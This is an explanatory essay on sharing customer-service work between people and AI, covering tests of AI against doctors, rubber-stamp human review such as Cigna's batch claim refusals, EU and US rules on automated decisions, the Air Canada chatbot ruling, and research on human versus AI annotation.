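To assign each step to whoever does it better, a firm has to measure how well people and AI each do it, and critics object that tests miss much of what matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2026 study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham that gives them some support. The study tested 21 language models on 29 standard medical cases, presented in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the other conditions that might explain the symptoms. A test of the final answers alone would have missed this. A service AI with the same weakness might usually name the right cause of a fault but fail to check for delivery damage when its first guess was wrong.

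Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that one widely used measure of progress is the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time. In one analysis of the same data, the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long. A bank that needs nearly every transfer to be right would have to use AI only for even shorter tasks. Margondai and colleagues also point out that many of the most impressive results come from companies testing their own products, as Microsoft did.

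People who want to assign steps by performance can reply that human skill is just as hard to measure. The psychiatrists in the early studies presumably thought they noticed things about a prisoner that a count of 21 facts left out, but nobody knew how well they predicted until Burgess checked. If service workers have a skill that helps customers, it should eventually affect something a firm can observe, such as repeat contact, complaints or how many customers stay. A firm needs another reason to pay for a skill that has no such effect.

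Criticism can improve tests that compare AI with physicians. Margondai and colleagues criticised the 2025 version of the Microsoft study because the physicians could not use search engines and the cases were extreme. The 2026 results include physicians with reference materials and a set of more ordinary cases. Both changes narrowed the AI's lead, but it was still 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the emergency cases.

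This reply is convincing when mistakes are discovered, but weaker when they stay hidden, as when a shop refuses an honest customer's claim and the customer never complains or comes back. Testing also can't determine how much that customer's loss should count, though a manager could decide that once and apply the decision to every claim.

Margondai and colleagues conclude that the human role "must be redesigned rather than defended", with people concentrating on specifying, checking and overseeing the work. They still see human advantages, including in long tasks that need high reliability and in unfamiliar problems, but those advantages have been shrinking. Where AI has overtaken experts, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or beating it in only a year or two. A shop that tested AI on refund claims in 2024 and left them to its staff would therefore need to test it again.

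## The case that human review is often only nominal

As AI takes over more of a service, checking its work becomes a larger part of people's jobs, but some critics doubt that this checking achieves much. They argue that the reviewer often lacks the time to examine a case, the information to judge it or the power to change the result, yet still takes the blame when something goes wrong. They object that firms say a person decides when software does, which doesn't imply that AI should decide more.

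### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. His health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, a doctor employed to review claims, signed the letter. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal Cigna records and found that the same medical director refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

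Cigna had a list, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged any mismatch for refusal. According to former employees, doctors then approved the refusals in batches without seeing the patients' records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 refusals took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

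PXDX is far simpler than a language model, but formally it is a common human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which software recommends and a qualified person decides. If the former employees are right, in practice the software did both the interpreting and the deciding.

The arrangement also changed which claims were worth refusing. Cigna had been paying many small claims because an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Batch approval made refusing them cheap. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna warned of "a negative customer experience" in its presentation, but added the test. In one document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX refusal.

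Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Van Terheyden then took the case to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He said he had helped build a similar system at another insurer,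 UnitedHealthcare. That company replied that its technology allows fast decisions that comply with the law, but did not say directly whether it uses such a system.

The records show how quickly doctors approved the refusals, but not how many refusals were wrong. A careful doctor might have upheld most of them. In that case the list was mostly right, but the doctors who signed the refusals still contributed nothing to the decisions.

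### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Giving reviewers more time might not be enough. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared what 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents expect of people with research on what people can do. Most of that research concerns courts, police and welfare agencies, but Green thinks much of the analysis also applies outside government.

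Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Green objects that an organisation can escape such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that staff must be free to depart from the software's advice, but people often use this freedom badly. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

People make mistakes both by trusting software too much and by overruling it when they shouldn't. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, affects experts too, and training reduces but doesn't eliminate it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants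 more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Controlled experiments have found similar problems. People who receive an algorithm's advice can make more accurate predictions than they would alone, but when they depart from the advice, they are usually wrong to do so. In experiments by Green and a colleague, participants also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust the recommendations more even when they were wrong.

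An algorithm can also change what people pay attention to. Judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score in simulated cases gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A fraud score might similarly lead a service worker to think mainly about fraud and overlook that the customer is ill or recently bereaved.

Green's explanation is that checking can be harder than the original job. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the software's bad predictions. The argument applies most clearly when the reviewer and the software estimate the same thing from the same facts, and less when the reviewer knows something the software does not, such as that a delivery van has just broken down. Human review has also worked in some places, including Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the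 errors made by software that scores the risk to children in families reported for neglect or abuse.

Most of these studies used risk scores and predate the spread of language models. Checking a drafted reply against a written refund policy is probably easier than judging whether a defendant will reoffend. But reviewers may miss a mistake more easily in a fluent draft than in a risk score.

### When review adds mistakes

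Even a fairly good reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose an insurer's AI refuses 1,000 claims, and 20 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, which removes 10 errors, but also overturns 2% of the 980 correct refusals, which adds about 20. After review there are about 30 wrong decisions instead of 20.

The reviewer gets 98% of the correct refusals right, which sounds impressive. But there are 49 correct refusals for every wrong one, so a small error rate among them outweighs a large success rate among the rest. If the reviewer's habits stay the same, the result depends on how often the AI is wrong:

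| Wrong AI decisions per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer removes | Errors the reviewer adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

This reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct when the AI makes about 38 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Replacing the AI with a better one could therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even though the reviewer works as before. Someone who approves everything would leave the number of errors at 20, fewer than this reviewer would leave. In general, review reduces errors only if the decisions a reviewer overturns are wrong more often than right.

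Some errors may be worse than others, which a simple count ignores. A wrong refusal can leave a patient with a bill they cannot pay, while a wrong payment costs the insurer a few hundred dollars. In the example, review removes 10 wrong refusals but adds about 20 wrong payments. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review is worth doing if a wrong refusal is more than about twice as bad as a wrong payment.

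### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot improve decisions may still be useful to a firm as someone to hold responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, the part designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, while the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

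One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were acting on wrong information. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

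A service worker who sees only an AI system's summary of a complaint also lacks information, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. If the summary leaves out the customer's photographs, the worker may approve an unfair refusal under their own name. The worker responsible for the AI agent's chats on Taobao had some of the kind of information those operators lacked, because a program flagged chats that were failing.

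Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked further, but they had not chosen the software. Green argues that leaders and vendors can praise an algorithm as better than people, then point to human oversight when someone criticises it. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected.

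These are a few prominent failures, most of them far from customer service. They show how blame can shift to the person nearest the machine, but not how often this happens to shop or bank workers.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness but not ordinary refund software. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Another article requires firms that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

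Article 14 therefore addresses much of what critics say reviewers lack. It requires firms to make good oversight possible, but it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

It also does not apply yet. The EU amended the law this year, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late.

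Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract. The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green describes, although the UK's data protection regulator has said that the rule still covers a decision that a human only rubber-stamps.

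In December 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the loophole. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because each lender decided independently whether to grant a loan. The court disagreed. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract. A bank employee who formally approves or refuses each loan may thus make no legal difference if the score effectively settles the matter. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so customers do not have to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

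The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could then automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Europe's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the proposal was still under negotiation in late October 2026. The present Article 22 therefore remains in force.

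### American rules and access to a person

When Cigna was approving refusals in batches, many American states already required an insurer's doctors to review claims before the insurer refused them on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A lawsuit against Cigna in California raised the same issue of whether an algorithm could provide the individual review that state law requires, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

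California has since tightened its rules with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed doctors and other qualified health professionals, and bars insurers from letting AI refuse care on those grounds. This rules out refusals that no clinician has seen. But Cigna's medical directors were also doctors, and the act offers weaker protection against a clinician who agrees with everything.

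Other rules let customers ask for a person, as California's 15-minute rule will. Under the GDPR, someone who receives a permitted automated decision can often demand that a person reconsider it. Green criticizes the right to human reconsideration because customers must act after the harm has happened, and many have neither the knowledge nor the means to do so. Cigna's estimate that 5% would appeal is consistent with this criticism.

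### Whether a firm can blame its chatbot

Courts have been less willing to let a firm pass responsibility to its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt also telephoned an employee, who gave the approximate reduced fare, but there was no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

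In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

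That was a small claim in British Columbia and does not bind other courts, but a German court has reached a similar conclusion about a much larger company. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google will challenge the judgment and says the case concerns isolated errors, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

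If other courts follow these rulings, a customer will not need to find a human who approved the wrong answer, and firms will be less able to deflect customers' claims by blaming reviewers. A firm could still pay the customer and then discipline the service worker who was supposed to be watching.

### How to tell whether review is real

Defenders of human review can reply that all this is an argument only against bad review. Van Terheyden's case supports them, because the outside doctor who read the record reached the right answer. Green accepts that better design could help but says how much is an open question. One promising method is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's, which makes it harder to go along with the AI.

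Green doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem, and would put the burden of proof on the organisation. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to publish evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and win public approval. A private firm could at least check whether people can oversee its own algorithms effectively. Four signs would help the firm, or a regulator, judge this.

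A reviewer needs enough time to open and read the file, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Longer reviews do not prove that anyone is thinking about the case, and they are expensive. At six minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 30,000 hours to review instead of 100. A firm that cannot afford this could review only the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and disclose that software decides the rest.

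If reviewers almost never overturn the AI's decisions, they may be approving everything. European and British regulators treat constant agreement as a warning sign in their guidance. But the AI may be right nearly every time, and pressure to disagree could make decisions worse. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would overturn 20 refusals in 1,000, while the harmful reviewer overturns about 30. The firm therefore needs someone else to re-examine a sample of both overturned and upheld decisions.

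A firm can slip cases with a known wrong recommendation into a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches errors. The firm also needs to plant many more correct recommendations than wrong ones, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly overturns them. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% would overturn only one in a set of 50, which is too few to tell a careful reviewer from a harmful one.

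Reviewers must be able to reject the AI's recommendation without asking the manager whose targets depend on it. They also need to know the work well enough to defend a different answer, which is harder if their skills fade because they review cases instead of handling them. Formal permission to refuse is little use if the firm punishes people for using it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Doctors who opened the files would clear far fewer, and a firm that wanted independent judgement would have to accept that.

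## Does better human input make a better service AI?

A reviewer sees a wrong refusal only after the AI has made it. People can also act earlier by giving the system better examples, annotations and written rules, and several studies have measured how much this helps.

### What makes an annotation useful

A label such as "manufacturing fault" on an old complaint helps an AI only if the label is correct, which depends partly on what the annotator knows. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had several groups label what German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. In a harder version of the task, annotators also had to mark the exact words that named it. Crowdworkers, recruited online, often marked half a sentence or split one phrase into several, which students did far less often.

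Clear instructions matter too. Two of the students thought every category needed a label, so they marked ambience and price as "neutral" in a sentence that mentioned only food and service. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that clarifying vague instructions made people agree more with each other and with AI models.

Annotators also need context. Wang and colleagues had two trained research assistants and a language model rate customers' moods in 500 Taobao chats. Their ratings mostly agreed, but the model lacked the customers' earlier history and mistook a neutral question about a payment function for a complaint. The research assistants also knew from experience that someone asking about a failed "red envelope" promotion is usually a little frustrated.

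Even a perfectly labeled sample can leave out rare problems. Suppose one complaint in 500 is about a sofa with a chemical smell. A random sample of 1,000 complaints would contain two such complaints on average, but would have about a 14% chance of containing none.

Since nobody has an answer key for most complaints, researchers often check whether annotators agree. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two workers each sort 100 refund claims into 90 genuine and 10 doubtful ones, and give the same label to 84. Had they handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

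κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two workers each flagged ten doubtful claims, but only two were the same. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), an account of AI agents at the Brazilian bank Nubank, treats values above 0.8 as a sign that labels are well defined.

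### Three raters against one expert

A firm that cannot afford an expert for every example can ask several cheaper annotators and take the majority answer. Suppose three people label a claim independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Together they are right 89.6% of the time, about as often as one expert with 90% accuracy. If there were five of them, they would be right 94.2% of the time.

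The calculation fails if the raters share a misunderstanding. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. In a milder case, a confusing rule might make everyone wrong on the same 10% of claims, while their other mistakes stay independent. Each person is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more raters with the same confusion could not raise that above 90%. The two students who misread the instructions would have outvoted a third who understood them if all three had labelled the same review.

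Asking one AI model several times has a similar weakness. Donhauser and colleagues ran a model five times on each sentence and kept the majority answer. Its labels agreed with each other far more than the students' or crowdworkers' did, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

Sometimes annotators disagree because they have different priorities. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. All three used the same scoring guide, yet the reliability scores for their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed the person's culture.

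Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that might match none of these approaches. A shop would have the same problem if some of its annotators rewarded generous replies to angry customers and others rewarded firm ones. Adding annotators would not help until someone decided which kind of reply the shop wanted.

### Airbnb's test during live service

Airbnb's pilot tested whether service workers give better input while they are helping customers. Previously, annotators had worked offline from old and simulated conversations, using spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and updating the models took three months. In the pilot, each of the 40 workers annotated about 11 cases a day, and updates took weeks. The four kinds of annotation typically took one to two minutes each, which added up to roughly an hour a day. Zhao and colleagues report that these workers still stayed about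 as productive as those who did no annotation.

Human experts and a language model then checked whether the annotations matched what the worker had done. For example, a worker might say that draft A was better but send draft B, or mark a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then advise the customer to cancel under it. Agreement between annotation and behaviour was higher in live service than offline. It was 0.923 versus 0.436 for document relevance, 0.832 versus 0.635 for the preferred draft, and 0.775 versus 0.721 for the decision to use a draft or not.

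These figures measure consistency more than correctness. If a worker gives bad advice from an outdated policy and marks that policy as relevant, the annotation passes the check.

The better test is what the annotations did for the AI. Airbnb compared its original system with versions it had retrained on offline and live annotations:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Original | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
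|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of the reply | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live annotations gave the best result on every measure, but offline annotations had already produced about 40% to 70% of each improvement. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of live annotations, because the test cases came from the same pilot as they did. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%.

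Part of the benefit came from using a language model to remove annotations that looked inconsistent or poorly grounded. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. The system found 70.8% of the relevant documents with this filter. Without it, the system found 67.0%, the same as with offline data, and the overlap in citations also fell to the offline level. Filtering barely changed helpfulness and correctness, even though the reply model learned from about a third fewer examples.

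The results also depended on how the engineers defined a good reply. When they trained a model on the drafts that workers had clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that workers had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. People may like a draft they would hesitate to send to a customer under their own name.

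Most of the annotations can wait until the conversation is over. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, delay made little difference to three of the four kinds. For the fourth, missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% when workers recorded it at once and 63.9% when they recorded it later. A likely reason is that a worker who has just checked an unwritten rule with a colleague knows what the system lacked, but an hour later remembers only the answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking for this annotation immediately when the customer can wait a little, and for the others afterwards.

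The gains were much smaller for stronger models. With the annotations, the helpfulness score of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rose from 0.379 to 0.606, while that of the largest, with 70 billion, rose from 0.632 to 0.644. Zhao and colleagues call the effect on helpfulness at the larger size mixed, though their scores show a small gain, and a somewhat larger one in citations, from 0.105 to 0.122. All these models are well behind today's best, so the pilot cannot show whether a current model would still learn much from such feedback. It also did not measure whether customers were more satisfied or came back less often with the same problem.

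### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Many developers now get much of their feedback from AI. To train a model on human preferences, they usually show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores millions of new replies. An AI can also choose between the two replies in place of a person. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Zhao and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their work, people write the principles and an AI applies them to individual replies.

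In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much human choices improve a reward model. The model initially averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks, and they tested different ways of improving its training data. When AI models alone filtered the data, the score rose by 0.1, which could be chance. When people saw only the conversation and the two replies, it rose by 0.4. It rose by 1.1 when they also had guidance on what a good answer to each message should contain, and by 3.2 when they also followed a checking procedure, using search engines and AI tools to verify facts and code.

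The same annotators worked under all three conditions, so most of the gain came from better instructions and tools. The best result is also hard to call purely human, because the rules allowed annotators to use AI for help, though not to rely on it entirely.

Liu and colleagues used a core of carefully checked examples to guide AI judges. Judges that saw similar cases with human labels produced data worth 0.9 points more than judges that did not. The researchers then sorted tens of millions of further examples without human annotators. A small, reliable set of human judgements can therefore guide a very large amount of AI labelling. The AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might need less guidance.

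Some researchers accept a little less human input to save money. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model as the annotator to reduce costs, but does not aim to fully replace human preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes having people judge the comparisons where their answers should help most and AI judge the rest.

Some tasks don't require people to express preferences, because a program can check the answer. Developers reward a model when its answer to a maths problem matches the known one or its code passes tests. A service firm could similarly reward an AI agent for refunding the right amount to the right account. However, Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often cannot capture more complex preferences.

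People may still have to supply the tasks even when a program checks the results. A program checked whether *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google AI agent that acts in virtual worlds, had done what it was told, but human participants explored each world and suggested most of the tasks. Someone who knows a shop's customers could similarly list the awkward requests the shop's AI agent should practise.

### Experts, crowds and AI as annotators

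AI annotators have done well in direct comparisons with human annotators. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen AI models, 165 crowdworkers and three PhD students, who were the researchers themselves, labelled texts using the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the AI models agreed with the students about as closely as the students agreed with each other. The crowdworkers agreed with the students much less.

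People and AI also tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that the text or the instructions were unclear. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically override an AI's when the two differ. But people and AI can agree on a wrong answer. The students also worked only from the written instructions, without discussing hard cases or looking anything up, so they had little chance to use knowledge the AI lacked.

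Donhauser and colleagues tested the labels by training models on them. An expert, an AI model, a group of students and a group of 30 crowdworkers each labelled the same 1,000 sentences. The researchers compared the trained models' answers with those of two experts on 924 other sentences. On the easy task, which was to say whether a sentence was positive or negative about food, service and so on, the source of the labels hardly mattered. A small Llama model scored 86.4 out of 100 when trained with the expert's labels, 85.7 with the students', 85.6 with the crowdworkers' and 84.9 with the AI's.

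On the hard task, the same type of model scored 71.5 with the expert's labels, 69.3 with the students', 66.2 with the AI's and 65.5 with the crowdworkers'. The expert may have had an advantage because experts also wrote the test answers. The AI annotator was a fairly small model that the researchers could run themselves. It cost well under a cent per sentence, far less than the 41 pence for three crowdworkers.

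*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examines the labelling of language that expresses an evaluation, and finds agreement too low for either human or AI labels to be a reliable basis for training. This was partly because the guidelines were unclear, and none of the human annotators was a native speaker of English. The paper recommends checking for every new task whether AI does better than trained non-experts.

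### Using a few hours of expert time

If AI can label the easy cases, people can concentrate on the hard ones. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this with transcripts of online tutoring. Two experts had spent six months writing and refining a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what tutors and students said. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six AI models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks. They then looked for remarks on which the models disagreed, using this score:

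D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of them that chose a particular label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. If six models all label a complaint "delivery damage", D is 0. If three label it "delivery damage" and three label it "manufacturing fault", D is 1 / 2.58, or 0.39. If all six choose different labels, D is 1.

Each expert spent about three hours labelling some of the disputed remarks and explaining their reasons. An AI model then rewrote the codebook from these explanations. AI models using the new version gave the same label as the experts 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% using the original codebook, which had taken six months. The improvement was largest for the labels the models had disagreed on most.

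Other uses of the experts' time worked less well. When they answered general questions about the rules without seeing the remarks, the best version reached 60.5%. When they only corrected new rules proposed by the AI, the result was hardly better than when the AI worked alone, and neither approach reliably improved on the original codebook. This suggests that a service firm would do better to show an upholsterer 50 photographs that AI models disagree about and ask for reasons than to ask the upholsterer to approve an AI-written policy.

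Before those three hours, the experts had years of training and had spent six months on the same project, working about 300 hours each by their own estimates. A newcomer could not have done the same. The result also comes from a single project with two experts, whose own labels were used as the correct answers.

### What Nubank still asks people for

Service firms rarely test human input this cleanly, but Nubank has published live results from systems that depend on it. Gupta and colleagues describe how the bank turns its written procedures for human staff into steps for an AI agent, and how its specialists then revise the steps. AI judges score the agent's conversations, but the bank trusts them only after human raters have reached a minimum level of agreement on the same criteria. In live comparisons with earlier versions, customer satisfaction rose in all five areas tested, from card delivery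 to debt management. The bank changed many things at once, so these results do not show how much the specialists contributed.

Nubank has since replaced part of its human testing with simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that new versions of an AI agent for bank cards took 4.4 days each, compared with 21.2 days for an earlier agent developed without simulation. However, the later team could build on the earlier agent's instructions and tools. The team also tried 29 configurations of AI models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. With the configuration it chose, the share of real customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

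The simulated customers wrote more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulations still correctly identified the best and worst of four earlier versions. People had supplied the labels used to adjust the bank's regular AI judges, and real customers decided whether a change had worked.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes another bank's system, which sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its developers had no labelled chats to learn from, so they too tested it on synthetic customers, with human checks as well. Simulation is especially useful for a new service, which has no past cases to annotate.

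### Who does the annotating

Firms can get human input from their own staff, as Airbnb did. Sometimes they don't have to ask staff for annotations. One support assistant learned the best workers' habits from past chats. Firms can also buy human input. The market for collecting and labelling data grew from an estimated $2.2 billion in 2022 to $3.8 billion in 2024, according to *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025). The report identified 116 outsourcing companies that label data or moderate content. About 80% of them do all the work in poorer countries, most often India.

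Demand is also moving towards expertise. Jafari and colleagues note that around 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, each expert has a lot of influence over the result, and high fees become affordable. At an assumed £100 an hour, the six hours that He's two experts spent would cost £600. At Donhauser's prices, £600 would pay for three crowdworkers to label each of about 1,460 sentences, which might be the better purchase for an easy task but probably not for a hard one.

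Less specialised annotators often work on much worse terms. Fairwork, a research project on working conditions, assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives annotation work to refugees and other people affected by conflict. Most of its roughly 125 active workers were in Syria. The company scored 6 out of 10 after making 14 changes during the assessment. It raised its minimum pay from 4 to 5 euros an hour, with higher rates for difficult tasks and medical expertise.

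Workers did not always receive all of that money. The company's first audit found that bank charges, currency conversion and other deductions could take up to 40% of expected earnings in some places, and it has since told its partner organisations to deduct no more than 10%. Annotators still work as freelancers from project to project, without paid time off. Fairwork gave no points for representation because it found too little evidence that the company would bargain with an independent body of workers. The company volunteered for the assessment, so conditions at firms that would refuse one may well be worse. The evidence from workers came from only 19 survey responses and six interviews.

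Alyanak and colleagues did not measure label quality, so their report cannot show whether better pay improves it. Donhauser's crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and did worse on the hard task than students who worked for course credits, but the two groups differed in more than pay. Testing the effect of pay properly would require paying similar annotators different rates to label the same examples and comparing their labels.

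There is better evidence about some narrower aspects of working conditions. Liu's annotators produced far more useful data when they had proper guidance and could look things up, both of which take time. Annotators paid per item lose money whenever they stop to check a fact, unless the rate allows for that time. Humans in the Loop tries to allow for it by timing short trials before setting a price per item, and it has agreed to ask workers how much time they spend redoing rejected work. Annotators deserve decent pay whether or not such measures improve the data.

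## Does a person with AI decide better than AI alone?

Good annotations improve an AI system before it handles a customer's case. Once the system can handle cases on its own, a firm also needs to know whether the answers get better or worse when a person makes the final decision.

### Two comparisons

Suppose a shop's service workers judge 80% of refund claims correctly by themselves and its AI judges 90% correctly. Workers who see the AI's recommendation before they decide get 86% right. This is augmentation, because a person with AI does better than the person alone. But the shop would make fewer mistakes if it left every claim to the AI. Synergy is a stricter standard, which requires a person with AI to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

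Researchers measure augmentation by comparing people working with and without AI. To test for synergy, they must also run the AI alone on the same cases, and many don't. If a company reports only that its staff improved with AI, that doesn't show whether it needs the staff for those decisions. Augmentation is still the right test when a person has to decide, as California law requires when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

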